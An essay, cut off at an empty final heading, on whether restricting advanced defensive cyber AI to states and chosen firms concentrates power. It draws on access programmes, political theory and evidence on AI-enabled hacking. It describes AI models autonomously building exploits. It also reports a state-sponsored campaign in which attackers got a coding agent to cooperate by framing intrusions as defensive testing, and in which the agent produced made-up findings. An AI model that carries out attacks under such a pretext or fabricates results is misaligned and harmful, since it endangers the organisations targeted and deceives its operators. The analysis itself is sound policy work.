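# Concentration of power when only states and chosen firms hold advanced defensive AI

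## The capabilities in question and who can use them

Defensive AI is artificial intelligence used to find and repair software flaws, detect network intrusions or analyse threats. Since April 2026 the companies that build the strongest models for this work, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI, have given them first, and sometimes only, to governments and organisations they approve. Their reason is that a model able to repair much of the world's software can also break into it. Restricting access divides the world into insiders with the capability and outsiders without it, and requires a gatekeeper, whether a company, a government or both, to decide who belongs where. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the result as a new centre of power in the security industry. Whether that power is a temporary side effect of caution or much harder to undo depends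 first on what the models can do and who can use them.

### A flaw in FreeBSD

In the weeks before April 7, 2026, a small team at Anthropic used an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search widely used software for security flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team put each program in an isolated environment with no internet connection and gave the model little more than a request to find a flaw. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely each was to contain one. Separate copies of the model then read the files, starting with the most likely, ran the program to test for suspected flaws, and wrote up what they found.

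One of the programs was FreeBSD, a free operating system common on servers. After several hours, the model had found a 17-year-old mistake in the part of FreeBSD that shares files across a network. The server copied part of each incoming message into a 96-byte block of memory, but its only length check allowed up to 400 bytes. A sender could write up to 304 bytes past the end of the block, overwriting memory that controls what the machine does next.

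Such a mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner does not intend. An exploit is a working way to use a vulnerability to gain access or control. Mythos Preview wrote one for this flaw with no human help after the first request. The exploit added an intruder's key to the list of keys the server accepts for its administrator account, which has full control of the system. It was too long for a single message, so the model split it across six. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, in this case by refusing data too long for the space. Until Anthropic reported the flaw, FreeBSD's maintainers did not know of it and had no patch, which made it a zero-day.

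A patch protects only those who install it. It also gives attackers a guide to the flaw, because anyone can compare the old and new code to see what changed. Carlini and colleagues note that much real damage comes from vulnerabilities with a public patch that machine owners have yet to apply. Owners now have less time to apply it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had cut the time from disclosed flaw to working exploit from weeks to hours. An exploit for one flaw in the core of Windows took 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

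Finding and exploiting software flaws now takes less skill and money than it did. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning. A thousand runs over OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. They found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings.

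A technology is dual-use if it can serve both protection and harm with little or no change, and Carlini and colleagues give unusually direct evidence that advanced defensive AI is dual-use. Anthropic's Mythos Preview gained its security skills through general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy rather than special training, and those improvements made it better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

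The FreeBSD case suggests that defenders would lose something if a model could repair flaws but not exploit them. A person reading the code would probably have judged the flaw harmless, since operating systems normally protect against this sort of overflow. The protection was missing at that spot, and Anthropic's researchers learned this only because the model's attack worked. Exploits also have a legitimate use for anyone with thousands of bug reports and too few people to handle them, because an exploit shows which report to take up first.

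### Cyber and analytic capabilities

Cyber capabilities include finding flaws, writing patches, testing whether an attack would succeed and spotting intruders. Analytic capabilities consist of reading and linking large volumes of records, messages or images. A bank can use them to trace fraud, and a police force to work out who knows whom.

The companies' programmes restrict the cyber family but hardly restrict the analytic one. When Anthropic released a public version of its strongest model in June, it diverted requests on certain subjects to a weaker model. Axios listed these as cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model, but not sifting records. In analytic work, then, a state's advantage over a citizen is mainly its records and its legal power to collect them. The two families therefore need separate treatment, although they overlap in practice, for example in detecting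 intruders.

### What the word "defensive" describes

A company checking its own code for flaws does the same work as someone preparing to break into a stranger's system, up to the point where the flaws are used. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the answers that users at different levels of access would get to the same request. The public model refused to write an exploit for a known flaw in a web library and offered safer help. The version for vetted users wrote the exploit but declined to run it against a live web address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive of the three, built the attack and tried it successfully on a test service.

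A model cannot determine from a web address who owns the machine behind it, so OpenAI vets users and allows them to test only systems they own or have permission to test. But ownership is only a rough guide to whether testing is acceptable. Anthropic searched FreeBSD's code, which it did not own, and reported what it found to the developers, which made users who installed the patch safer. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lets approved users do the same if they report flaws through the proper channels.

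Monitoring one's own network and monitoring a population involve much the same technique. Security staff gather records of logins, connections and file transfers, and a model links them and flags whatever looks wrong. In an office, this catches intruders. Applied to a city's telephone records, the same method flags people. The two uses differ in who is watched, whether they agreed to it and what the watcher may do to them, none of which is a property of the model. Anthropic appears to recognise this difficulty. In the October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, the company said it was more cautious about applicants who mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because of the greater risk that they would pass capabilities on or repurpose them. It also considers whether someone could compel an applicant to hand over access.

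The distinction between receiving a finished patch and prompting a model freely is firmer than distinctions based on ownership or good intentions, because a developer can enforce it in software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest when a user has direct access and can steer the model towards harm. A customer who receives only a patch or an alert cannot do this. Claude Security, a scanning product for business customers, can therefore run on Mythos 5 for people who may not use the model itself. It searches code they own and returns each flaw with a severity rating and a suggested repair. The separation is still slightly imperfect, because an attacker can learn a lot from a patch.

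"Defensive" describes a model's use and interface far more than the model itself. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. On a test of scientific work, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and the difference came from tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. OpenAI said in May that it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend to make it significantly more skilled.

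OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of a set of advanced requests, such as defeating a login system, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it is built on, completed 1.5%. The cyber version had some extra training in finding zero-days and building exploits. Yet the general model did better than the cyber version in one hard test of exploit-writing, under the standard limits, once OpenAI had lifted the outer layer of safeguards. The companies are mostly restricting permission to use abilities that their general models already have.

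### The access programmes of 2026

The policy behind the programmes is called differential access. Ee and Kraprayoon coined the term in a 2025 report, and in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) they use it to mean a strategy of tilting the balance towards defence by shaping who gets advanced AI capabilities for security work. Defenders receive a capability earlier than likely attackers, or in a fuller form. The benefit is the lead time before outsiders, including attackers, have something comparable. The 2025 report proposed small coalitions between AI developers and firms whose software everyone else depends on, and named Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as candidates. All three later joined the first large programme.

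That programme, Project Glasswing, began on April 7, 2026. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group made up mostly of large American firms. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put the group at about 40 organisations, and Anthropic later counted roughly 50 partners. OpenAI, by contrast, said it wanted to spread defensive tools widely while keeping out bad actors. It had launched Trusted Access for Cyber earlier in the year, and on April 14 it added tiers that gave users stronger capabilities if they passed stricter identity checks, up to a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. But in May it released GPT-5.5-Cyber only in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure.

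On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They extended the programme to power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and many of them maintain code on which other organisations and governments rely. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Ranking candidates by how many people an attack could affect is defensible when places are few, but it almost inevitably favours large organisations. Anthropic conceded that about 200 members would not be enough. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards good enough for general release.

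A week later Anthropic released a Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, to the public anyway. Fable 5 avoids part of the problem by sending risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead of trying to separate good ones from bad precisely. An Anthropic manager told Axios that this would also divert some legitimate security work. Those who already had access to Mythos Preview received Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic has kept this pairing through every version since, apart from an interruption that same month, when the US government ordered it to suspend both models.

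Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI reorganised its own scheme on August 10, days after it had postponed a new model, Astra, because tests showed critical hacking ability. The scheme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue eases the safeguards on general models for ordinary defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds the specialised cyber models. On September 30, Google also restricted the release of its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, withholding it from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

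In October Anthropic turned its Cyber Verification Program, until then a single grade of access to lesser models, into the main route to Mythos. The programme has three tiers, and since November each of them has included Mythos 5.2:

- Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and the checking of suspected flaws. Organisations and individuals may apply, on any paid plan. An individual shows a government photo identity document and may have to take a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
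- Red Team Access adds the writing of exploits and authorised attacks on a client's or employer's systems. Only organisations may apply, for up to 75 users, and they must run background checks and show evidence such as a security certificate or a recognised testing accreditation. A small testing firm without an accreditation needs, among other things, a year-old business registration and two certified testers. The target is two weeks, and reviews are running late.
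- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, flight operations and transfers between banks, with up to 25 users per organisation. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government and sets no target date. Anthropic assigned the members of Glasswing to this tier without requiring them to qualify again.

Anthropic keeps records of use in every tier by default to watch for abuse, and it may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. An approved firm needs further approval for each service in which it uses the model on behalf of customers. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

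OpenAI's newest specialised model appeared on November 5. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within limits set by the researcher. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that it would go at first to a small number of approved customers. OpenAI requires separate approval for this model, even for members of Daybreak Red. A paid contract does not guarantee access, and OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen security beyond its own organisation.

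On December 1 OpenAI added a second way for customers to access its cyber models, through Amazon's cloud service, for those eligible there. Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026) names the bank JPMorgan Chase as a user and adds that OpenAI is offering customers in essential services $50,000 each in credits, up to a total of $25 million, enough for 500 organisations.

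Anthropic and OpenAI have partly swapped positions on access since the spring. In April, Anthropic had a closed list of users while OpenAI had a broad one. By December, an independent researcher with a passport and a paid subscription could apply to use Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, though with exploit-writing still blocked. The same researcher could get only Daybreak Blue from OpenAI, which eases the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and some earlier models but leaves them at full strength on the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Anthropic's product page is still mostly about vetted organisations, so individuals may be slow to learn that they qualify.

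### Who holds what in December 2026

The developers' own staff are outside all these arrangements and need no one else's approval to use the models. They had Mythos Preview for weeks before any partner did. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system, any of which could give an intruder greater privileges.

The people at the other end run open-weight models, whose parameters the developer has published so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter them. No one can deny these users access or stop them from removing safeguards. Based on past trends, Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that such models are about eight months behind the best, and Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. By either estimate, Mythos Preview's lead would end around the turn of the year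 or in the first half of 2027, by which time the insiders will have Mythos 5.2.

Despite its restrictions, Anthropic lets anyone use its general public models to review code, look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, patch known problems and sort security alerts. Ordinary users cannot use them for dual-use work, such as taking malware apart or proving that a flaw is exploitable.

| Group | What its members can use | On what terms |
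|---|---|---|
| Developers' own staff | New models before release, with safeguards off where the work requires it | The company's internal rules |
| Governments | Anthropic's tiers, including Mythos 5.2; OpenAI's Daybreak | By application; the US government also helps to review Anthropic's top tier |
| Selected firms | Mythos 5.2 with Specialized Access, GPT-6 Cyber, Gemini 4 Argon | Glasswing membership or case-by-case approval; for Argon, Google's restricted release of September |
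| Verified organisations | Mythos 5.2 with Defense or Red Team Access; GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | Proof of identity, security controls and, for the higher tiers, evidence of testing work |
| Verified individuals | Mythos 5.2 with Defense Access; GPT-6 Sol and some earlier models with eased safeguards through Daybreak Blue | Proof of identity; a paid plan at Anthropic |
| The public | Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and other general models | Full safeguards |
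| Users of open-weight models | Whatever developers have published, about eight months behind on Ee and Kraprayoon's estimate | Suitable hardware; users can remove the safeguards |

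## What it means for access to concentrate or entrench power

The access programmes of 2026 give some organisations a tool that others lack. Whether that concentrates power, let alone entrenches it, depends partly on what "power" means, and political theorists disagree about that.

### Power to act and power over others

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) distinguishes two main uses of the word: power to do something, which is an ability, and power over someone, which is a relation. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought of power in the first sense, as the means a person now has of getting some good later. For the political scientist Robert Dahl, one party has power over another if it can get the other to do what it otherwise would not. The two uses fit together if power over others is one ability among many, the ability to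 impose one's will, though *The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh, 2023) describes them as rival conceptions. Like other abilities, power over others can exist without anyone using it.

A hospital that uses an AI model to find and repair flaws in its records system can keep treating patients, but it has no more power over others than before. Protection becomes power over others when the protected party has a rival it used to fear. Suppose two states can each shut down the other's electricity grid through flaws in the control software, and each holds back because the other would retaliate. If one of them repairs its own grid with a restricted model, it can threaten the other without fear of retaliation, even though it has gained no new weapon. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, an AI governance essay by Stead and Hobbs, lists a military version of this danger, in which an AI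 advantage is large enough to neutralise rivals' deterrence and defence.

The argument holds only if one side's defenses are nearly complete, since a rival could retaliate through a single unrepaired system, and if the rival has no other way to retaliate, such as sanctions or missiles. The defenses must also protect only that side. When Anthropic reported the FreeBSD flaw, everyone who ran FreeBSD could install the patch, including Anthropic's competitors and America's adversaries. Repairs to shared software protect both sides, so one side gains power over the other by repairing systems that only it runs, while the other side cannot repair its own.

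### When an advantage entrenches itself

Complaints about restricted access often fail to distinguish four claims: that access is unequal, that the gap is large, that it lasts, and that it reinforces itself. Unequal access is documented. The gap looks large for writing exploits and smaller for ordinary code review, which the public models also do.

How long the advantage will last is harder to judge. Open-weight models may catch up with any given model within months, but insiders could still stay ahead for years if they always have a newer one by then. Even a lead that long would entrench their power only if the lead itself makes the gap harder to close over time.

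An entrenched advantage makes itself harder to remove over time. Starr (2019), in *Entrenchment*, uses the word more loosely, for changes that opponents will find hard to undo, and notes that people sometimes overturn them. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, study how incumbents insulate themselves from democratic change. Courts and scholars mostly watch for formal methods, such as changing election rules, but Levinson and Sachs argue that incumbents can get the same result through policies that strengthen their allies or weaken their opponents. If an access programme entrenched anyone, it would do so in this second way, because it doesn't forbid anyone from building a rival model. Such entrenchment is hard to tell from ordinary success, so it helps to decide beforehand what would count as evidence against it. There are four feedback loops to look for.

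The most obvious way access can entrench power is through money. Firms with access sell better security than their competitors, earn more, and spend the proceeds on keeping that access, through accreditations, staff or, for a developer, the next model. If this is happening, security firms with access should take customers from similar firms without it, and the gap should widen with each model release. Stable market shares would be evidence against it. OpenAI's offer of credits to essential services is consistent with either possibility, since it costs the company money now but may win long-term customers.

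Data could work in a similar way. Insiders' use of a model produces records of real attacks and failed repairs, which a developer could use to improve its next model if its terms allowed. This feedback loop would be weak if developers without such records caught up just as fast. The early evidence is against a strong loop, since Mythos Preview acquired its security skills without special training.

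Insiders may also gain influence over the rules because they understand the technology and advise officials, and they have a reason to keep entry requirements strict. Easier admission over time, especially for insiders' direct competitors, would be evidence against this feedback loop. Anthropic's move from a closed list in April to open applications by the autumn is modest evidence against it, because Anthropic made the change itself and could reverse it. A rule change adopted despite insiders' opposition would be stronger evidence.

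The last loop is dependence. An organisation that receives finished patches has less need to employ people who can find flaws, and after some years it may be unable to do without its supplier. Stead and Hobbs note that dependence can arise because a technology becomes essential or because the alternatives disappear. Evidence that customers switch suppliers easily, or manage well with open-weight models, would weaken this argument. Dependence is hard to notice early because outsiders are better protected than before while it forms.

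The gap between open-weight models and the most advanced ones helps show whether access is entrenching power. If open-weight models are eight months behind this year, twelve next year and eighteen the year after, something is probably reinforcing the lead. A constant or shrinking gap would suggest ordinary competition, although dependence on the leading models could still grow.

Self-reinforcement is only one part of what Stead and Hobbs call extreme AI-driven power concentration. By their definition, AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Stead and Hobbs include uneven access to models among the ways to acquire such power, alongside uneven access to chips and data centres. None of the 2026 programmes comes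 close to meeting the full definition, which Stead and Hobbs designed for outcomes as grave as the seizure of a state.

Another way to define concentration is by the checks it removes. Laws, elections, the spread of money and armed force among many people, and access to reliable information all limit what powerful people can do, and AI could let someone overcome those limits. This definition gives cause for concern much earlier, for example if the only experts able to inspect a government's software needed that government's approval to use the necessary AI tools.

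Hamilton (2025) sets an even lower threshold in *Digital Domination*. He argues that AI companies already make their users less free because they can influence them without being accountable for it, whether or not they interfere on purpose. A gatekeeper that could abuse its position but never does would therefore meet his threshold, but not that of Stead and Hobbs, who hold that power must be exercised before it causes harm.

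### The benevolent gatekeeper

Hamilton takes his idea of freedom from the philosopher Philip Pettit. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), Pettit says that a person is free when they are not subject to the will of another, even a benevolent other. He calls this freedom as non-domination, and also calls it "republican" because he traces it to the Roman republic. Its main rival is freedom as non-interference, which Pettit associates with the twentieth-century philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Berlin compared a person's options to doors, and held that freedom requires all of them to be open, not just the one the person wants to use. Otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Pettit agrees, and adds that there must be no doorkeeper, because if someone can shut a door at will, others go through it only because he lets them.

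Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, hold that a person is free in a choice to the extent that nobody else has an uncontrolled ability to interfere with it. Interference includes blocking an option, penalizing it, threatening to do so, and deceiving the person about it. Protection against interference must hold no matter how other people's wishes change, so it is not enough that they are unlikely to want to interfere.

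The standard example is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* extends it to a slave who learns to read his master's moods and keep him happy, so that the master interferes less each year. The slave is becoming freer on the non-interference view, while republicans think he is better off but no freer.

Imagine a developer with the only model that can test hospital equipment properly. It has never refused a deserving applicant or withdrawn access without good cause. A testing firm with three employees applied, waited two days and has worked undisturbed since. The firm has lost no freedom on Berlin's view, but it has on Pettit's if the developer may withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees a breach of its policies, as Anthropic may. Suppose the firm finds an embarrassing flaw in one of the developer's other products.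 The firm has a reason to hesitate before publishing, although nobody has threatened it. It then fails what Pettit calls the eyeball test, which people pass if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

A developer dominates firms when they depend on its model. Once a firm's clients expect tests that only this model can do, losing access means losing the business, and Pettit counts the freedom to trade among the basic liberties. He makes a similar point about people in urgent need, who are open to domination because they may have to rely on others' charitable or exploitative offers. But he treats an offer that one can reject as adding an option, which suggests that a developer who refuses a newcomer is only withholding a benefit. A hobbyist who would just enjoy using the model has a much weaker complaint than a dependent firm. So does a firm with a second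 supplier, since Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree that depends partly on what the interferer would lose by interfering.

### Objections to Pettit, and the problem of public authority

An old objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to William Paley in 1785, is that non-domination is just secure non-interference. On this view, if there is almost no chance that the developer will cut the firm off, the firm has lost almost nothing. Pettit answers that a very kind master also offers security but is still a master, and that the remedy is to make him less of one. Someone who cares only about the likelihood of interference could be content with a well-run company and a good record, while Pettit would want the firm to have something like a right of appeal. Pettit's view is stronger where access lasts for years, because companies change owners and managers, and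 a good record under the current ones is weak evidence of how their successors will behave.

Non-domination cannot be all that matters, however. A community could regulate its members' lives down to the smallest detail, always under known and fair rules, and its members would have no master but little freedom of choice. An access scheme that refused every applicant under equally fair rules would have the same defect, and the flaws would stay unrepaired.

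Other critics think Pettit finds domination in too many places. Gädeke (2019), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, argues that defining domination as a capacity to interfere is either far too broad or ends up being a view about interference after all. This worry is most serious for public authority. A state strong enough to protect people from one another is strong enough to interfere with any of them, so everyone who lives under a government might seem to be dominated.

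Pettit accepts that any such state could dominate its citizens, but he replies that power does not dominate people who control it. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on a day's notice. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight, but he does so on her terms. Citizens can be in a similar position with a state if they share control of it equally, through elections, laws that limit officials, and courts and a press where they can challenge those officials. Those who lose from a decision can then regard it as tough luck, with no reason to suspect that it reflects a will hostile or indifferent to them.

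Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, uses this reply against Pettit, arguing that if the people are strong enough to control the state, they are strong enough to crush any individual. He imagines a slave with three kindly masters, any two of whom could together overpower him. The slave can act only if they jointly allow it, and Simpson thinks everyone who lives in society is in much the same position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives Lovett's answer, which distinguishes groups that could conceivably form from groups whose members can already count on one another. Students could drive a professor out of the room, but they don't dominate the professor because none of them has reason to expect the rest to join in. Diners in an expensive restaurant do dominate a homeless man there, because they can expect support if they want him removed.

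A gatekeeper is an organised body that can switch off an account, and its applicants have little of the control over it that Pettit asks for. They do not choose its managers. American voters have an indirect say where their government helps to review applications, but a hospital in Kenya has none. Some republicans ask for less, holding that power is not arbitrary if effective, publicly known rules reliably constrain it. Anthropic's published criteria go some way towards meeting this standard, but its discretion to withdraw access leaves its power partly unconstrained.

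### A vaccine, a firearm and a fire engine

When a vaccine is scarce, a health authority may give it to nurses first. Few people object, even though the inequality can be a matter of life and death. The priority ends when supply catches up, anyone can check the rule for who qualifies, and nurses who stay healthy can look after the people still waiting. A nurse also cannot use her immunity to threaten anyone or to keep others from the vaccine.

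A police monopoly on firearms has no end date, and it gives the police power over everyone else. It can still be acceptable if it makes the public safer and the public controls it through laws on when officers may shoot, courts that hear complaints, and elected overseers. Without those controls, Pettit would call the monopoly domination even if no officer ever fired a gun.

In the third case, a private company owns the only fire engine in town and has attended every fire. No house has burned down because of its choices, but a shopkeeper would hesitate to quarrel with the owner. The monopoly may also become entrenched, because fees pay for the crew's training while everyone else forgets how to fight fires. The town could remove much of the domination without buying the engine by requiring the company to attend every fire at a published price and penalizing it for refusing.

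Restricted AI has some of the features that make the vaccine queue acceptable. Individual restrictions have been short. Anthropic released a public model of the same class as Mythos Preview, with safeguards, two months after Project Glasswing began. But each stronger model can start a new queue, often with the same organisations at the front. The criteria for access to Anthropic's lower tiers are fairly public. They are much less public for the original members of Glasswing, whom Anthropic chose, and for GPT-6 Cyber, where OpenAI grants access case by case. Outsiders benefit far more when insiders repair software that everyone uses than when they repair only their own.

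A programme that fixes shared code and expands quickly is therefore comparable to the vaccine. A small hospital that relies on one company's alerts is more like the shopkeeper in a town with one fire engine. A tool that writes working exploits is more like a firearm. Public control makes a police monopoly on firearms tolerable, but the companies that distribute these tools are under little such control, apart from the US government's role in reviewing Anthropic's top tier.

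## The case for restriction: keeping attacks out of reach

Anthropic and OpenAI justify their control over access by the damage attackers could do with the same models. If the alternative is a wave of break-ins at hospitals and power companies, then a gatekeeper whom applicants cannot vote out may be a price worth paying. The argument has five premises:

1. The capability would let people with little skill do serious harm.
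2. Likely attackers do not already have it.
3. The restriction keeps it from them.
4. Insiders use the lead time to protect other people as well as themselves.
5. No milder safeguard would do.

If all five are true, developers have good reason to restrict access for as long as they stay true. If attackers already have the capability, restricting it mainly keeps it from defenders. If the capability leaks, attackers have it while most defenders don't, which may be worse than no restriction. If insiders protect only themselves, everyone else gets a few months' delay and then faces the attacks unprepared.

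### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most general form of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, but Bostrom thinks this may be luck, since nobody knows how to undo an invention. He imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with common household materials. Threats of punishment would not save such a world, because among billions of people a few want destruction for its own sake.

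Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop their citizens from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve its coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He considers four remedies: holding back dangerous technologies, changing what people want, much more effective preventive policing, and stronger global governance. In an extreme form of this policing, everyone would wear a device that records them constantly. Bostrom does not recommend building such a system now and accepts that a despot could use it, but he thinks people would have a reason to want it if the world were vulnerable.

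Hacking models fall well short of a black ball. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. No known cyberattack comes close. But his point about motives still applies. A government can deter another government by threatening to retaliate, but such threats do little to deter thousands of anonymous criminals, so the danger depends on how many people can attack as well as how skilled the best attackers are.

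Unlike Bostrom's household bomb, software can also be repaired, so a period of restriction could leave the world permanently safer, with the restricted model doing much of the repair work. Restricting a hacking model is much easier to justify than permanent surveillance because it only has to last until the repairs are done. But this argument depends on the repairs happening.

### Attacks by people with little skill

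Until 2025, attackers mostly used language models as assistants for jobs such as translating or writing phishing messages. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a campaign that marked a change. Anthropic detected it in September 2025, disclosed it that November, and attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group built software around Anthropic's coding agent, got the model to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive testing, and directed the agent at about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government.

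The model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It scouted networks, exploited flaws, collected passwords, moved from machine to machine and sorted the stolen data, while people stepped in at a few decision points. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The model's output also contained exaggerated and made-up findings, so the operators had to check it by hand.

This campaign is better evidence that AI saves attackers labour than that it gives them new skills. The operators were state-sponsored and knew how to build the software that coordinated the attacks. Their hacking tools were mostly free and unsophisticated, and the new element was the volume of attacks. The campaign shows that AI can let a capable team do the work of several, but the case for restriction depends on AI enabling attacks by people who could not have carried them out before.

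The exploit that Anthropic's untrained engineers got overnight is some evidence that Mythos reduces the skill an attack requires. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes an unnamed person as saying that Mythos finds more with a weaker prompt than earlier models, which needed longer and more complicated instructions. This lowers the barrier to entry even if, as the headline suggests, the broader fears are exaggerated.

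The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers more independent evidence. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes tests in which the model had to break into systems to retrieve hidden text. The model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In a longer test called The Last Ones, it had to take over a simulated company network of about 20 machines. This requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

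AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone directed it to and gave it access. However, nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. This matters because, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre noted in March, attacks by current models tend to be fairly easy to detect. But the Centre also estimated that a full attempt at a similar simulated attack cost about £65, so an attacker could afford to fail many times, at least where nobody is monitoring the network.

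How much of this was new with Mythos differs between finding flaws and exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit-writing. On these tests, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some sceptics had considered just as good, was two to three months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners.

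The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities published by 21 organisations and found that the number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for Project Glasswing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. The best counter-example is curl, a free program that is one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners already, and Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

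Critics have gone further. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the security expert Bruce Schneier called the announcement a marketing stunt, and that Anthropic's argument for restriction is weaker if older models can do much the same. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that AI developers need enormous investment and have a commercial motive to advertise how dangerous their products are. They add that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched machines. They think AI does not yet get attackers into networks whose owners take basic precautions.

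Independent tests of exploit-writing support Anthropic's claims, even if the company has a motive to exaggerate. Newer evidence also weakens the claim about basic precautions. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, describe an experiment at Epoch AI in which they and four colleagues imitated an unsophisticated hacker attacking the Firefox browser. They used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes fixes in the browser's code before they reach users. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to find the underlying flaws and built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. It did this for all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26, so even people who had installed every available update were exposed.

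Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. But building the environment and experimenting with it brought the total above $100,000, and a similar sum spent on Google Chrome produced no working attack. So setting up the experiment required expertise, but repeating it required little. Even so, a skilled criminal could prepare such a system once and rent it to people who couldn't build it themselves.

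Evidence of serious harm outside laboratories is thinner. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical flaws disclosed in October, which some people called "Black October", as the moment when the risks started to materialise. A disclosed flaw has not necessarily been exploited, however, and Lambert reads the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system is working. The case for restriction is therefore strongest for models that write exploits, and it rests more on what attackers could soon do than on known attacks.

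### How far behind open-weight models are

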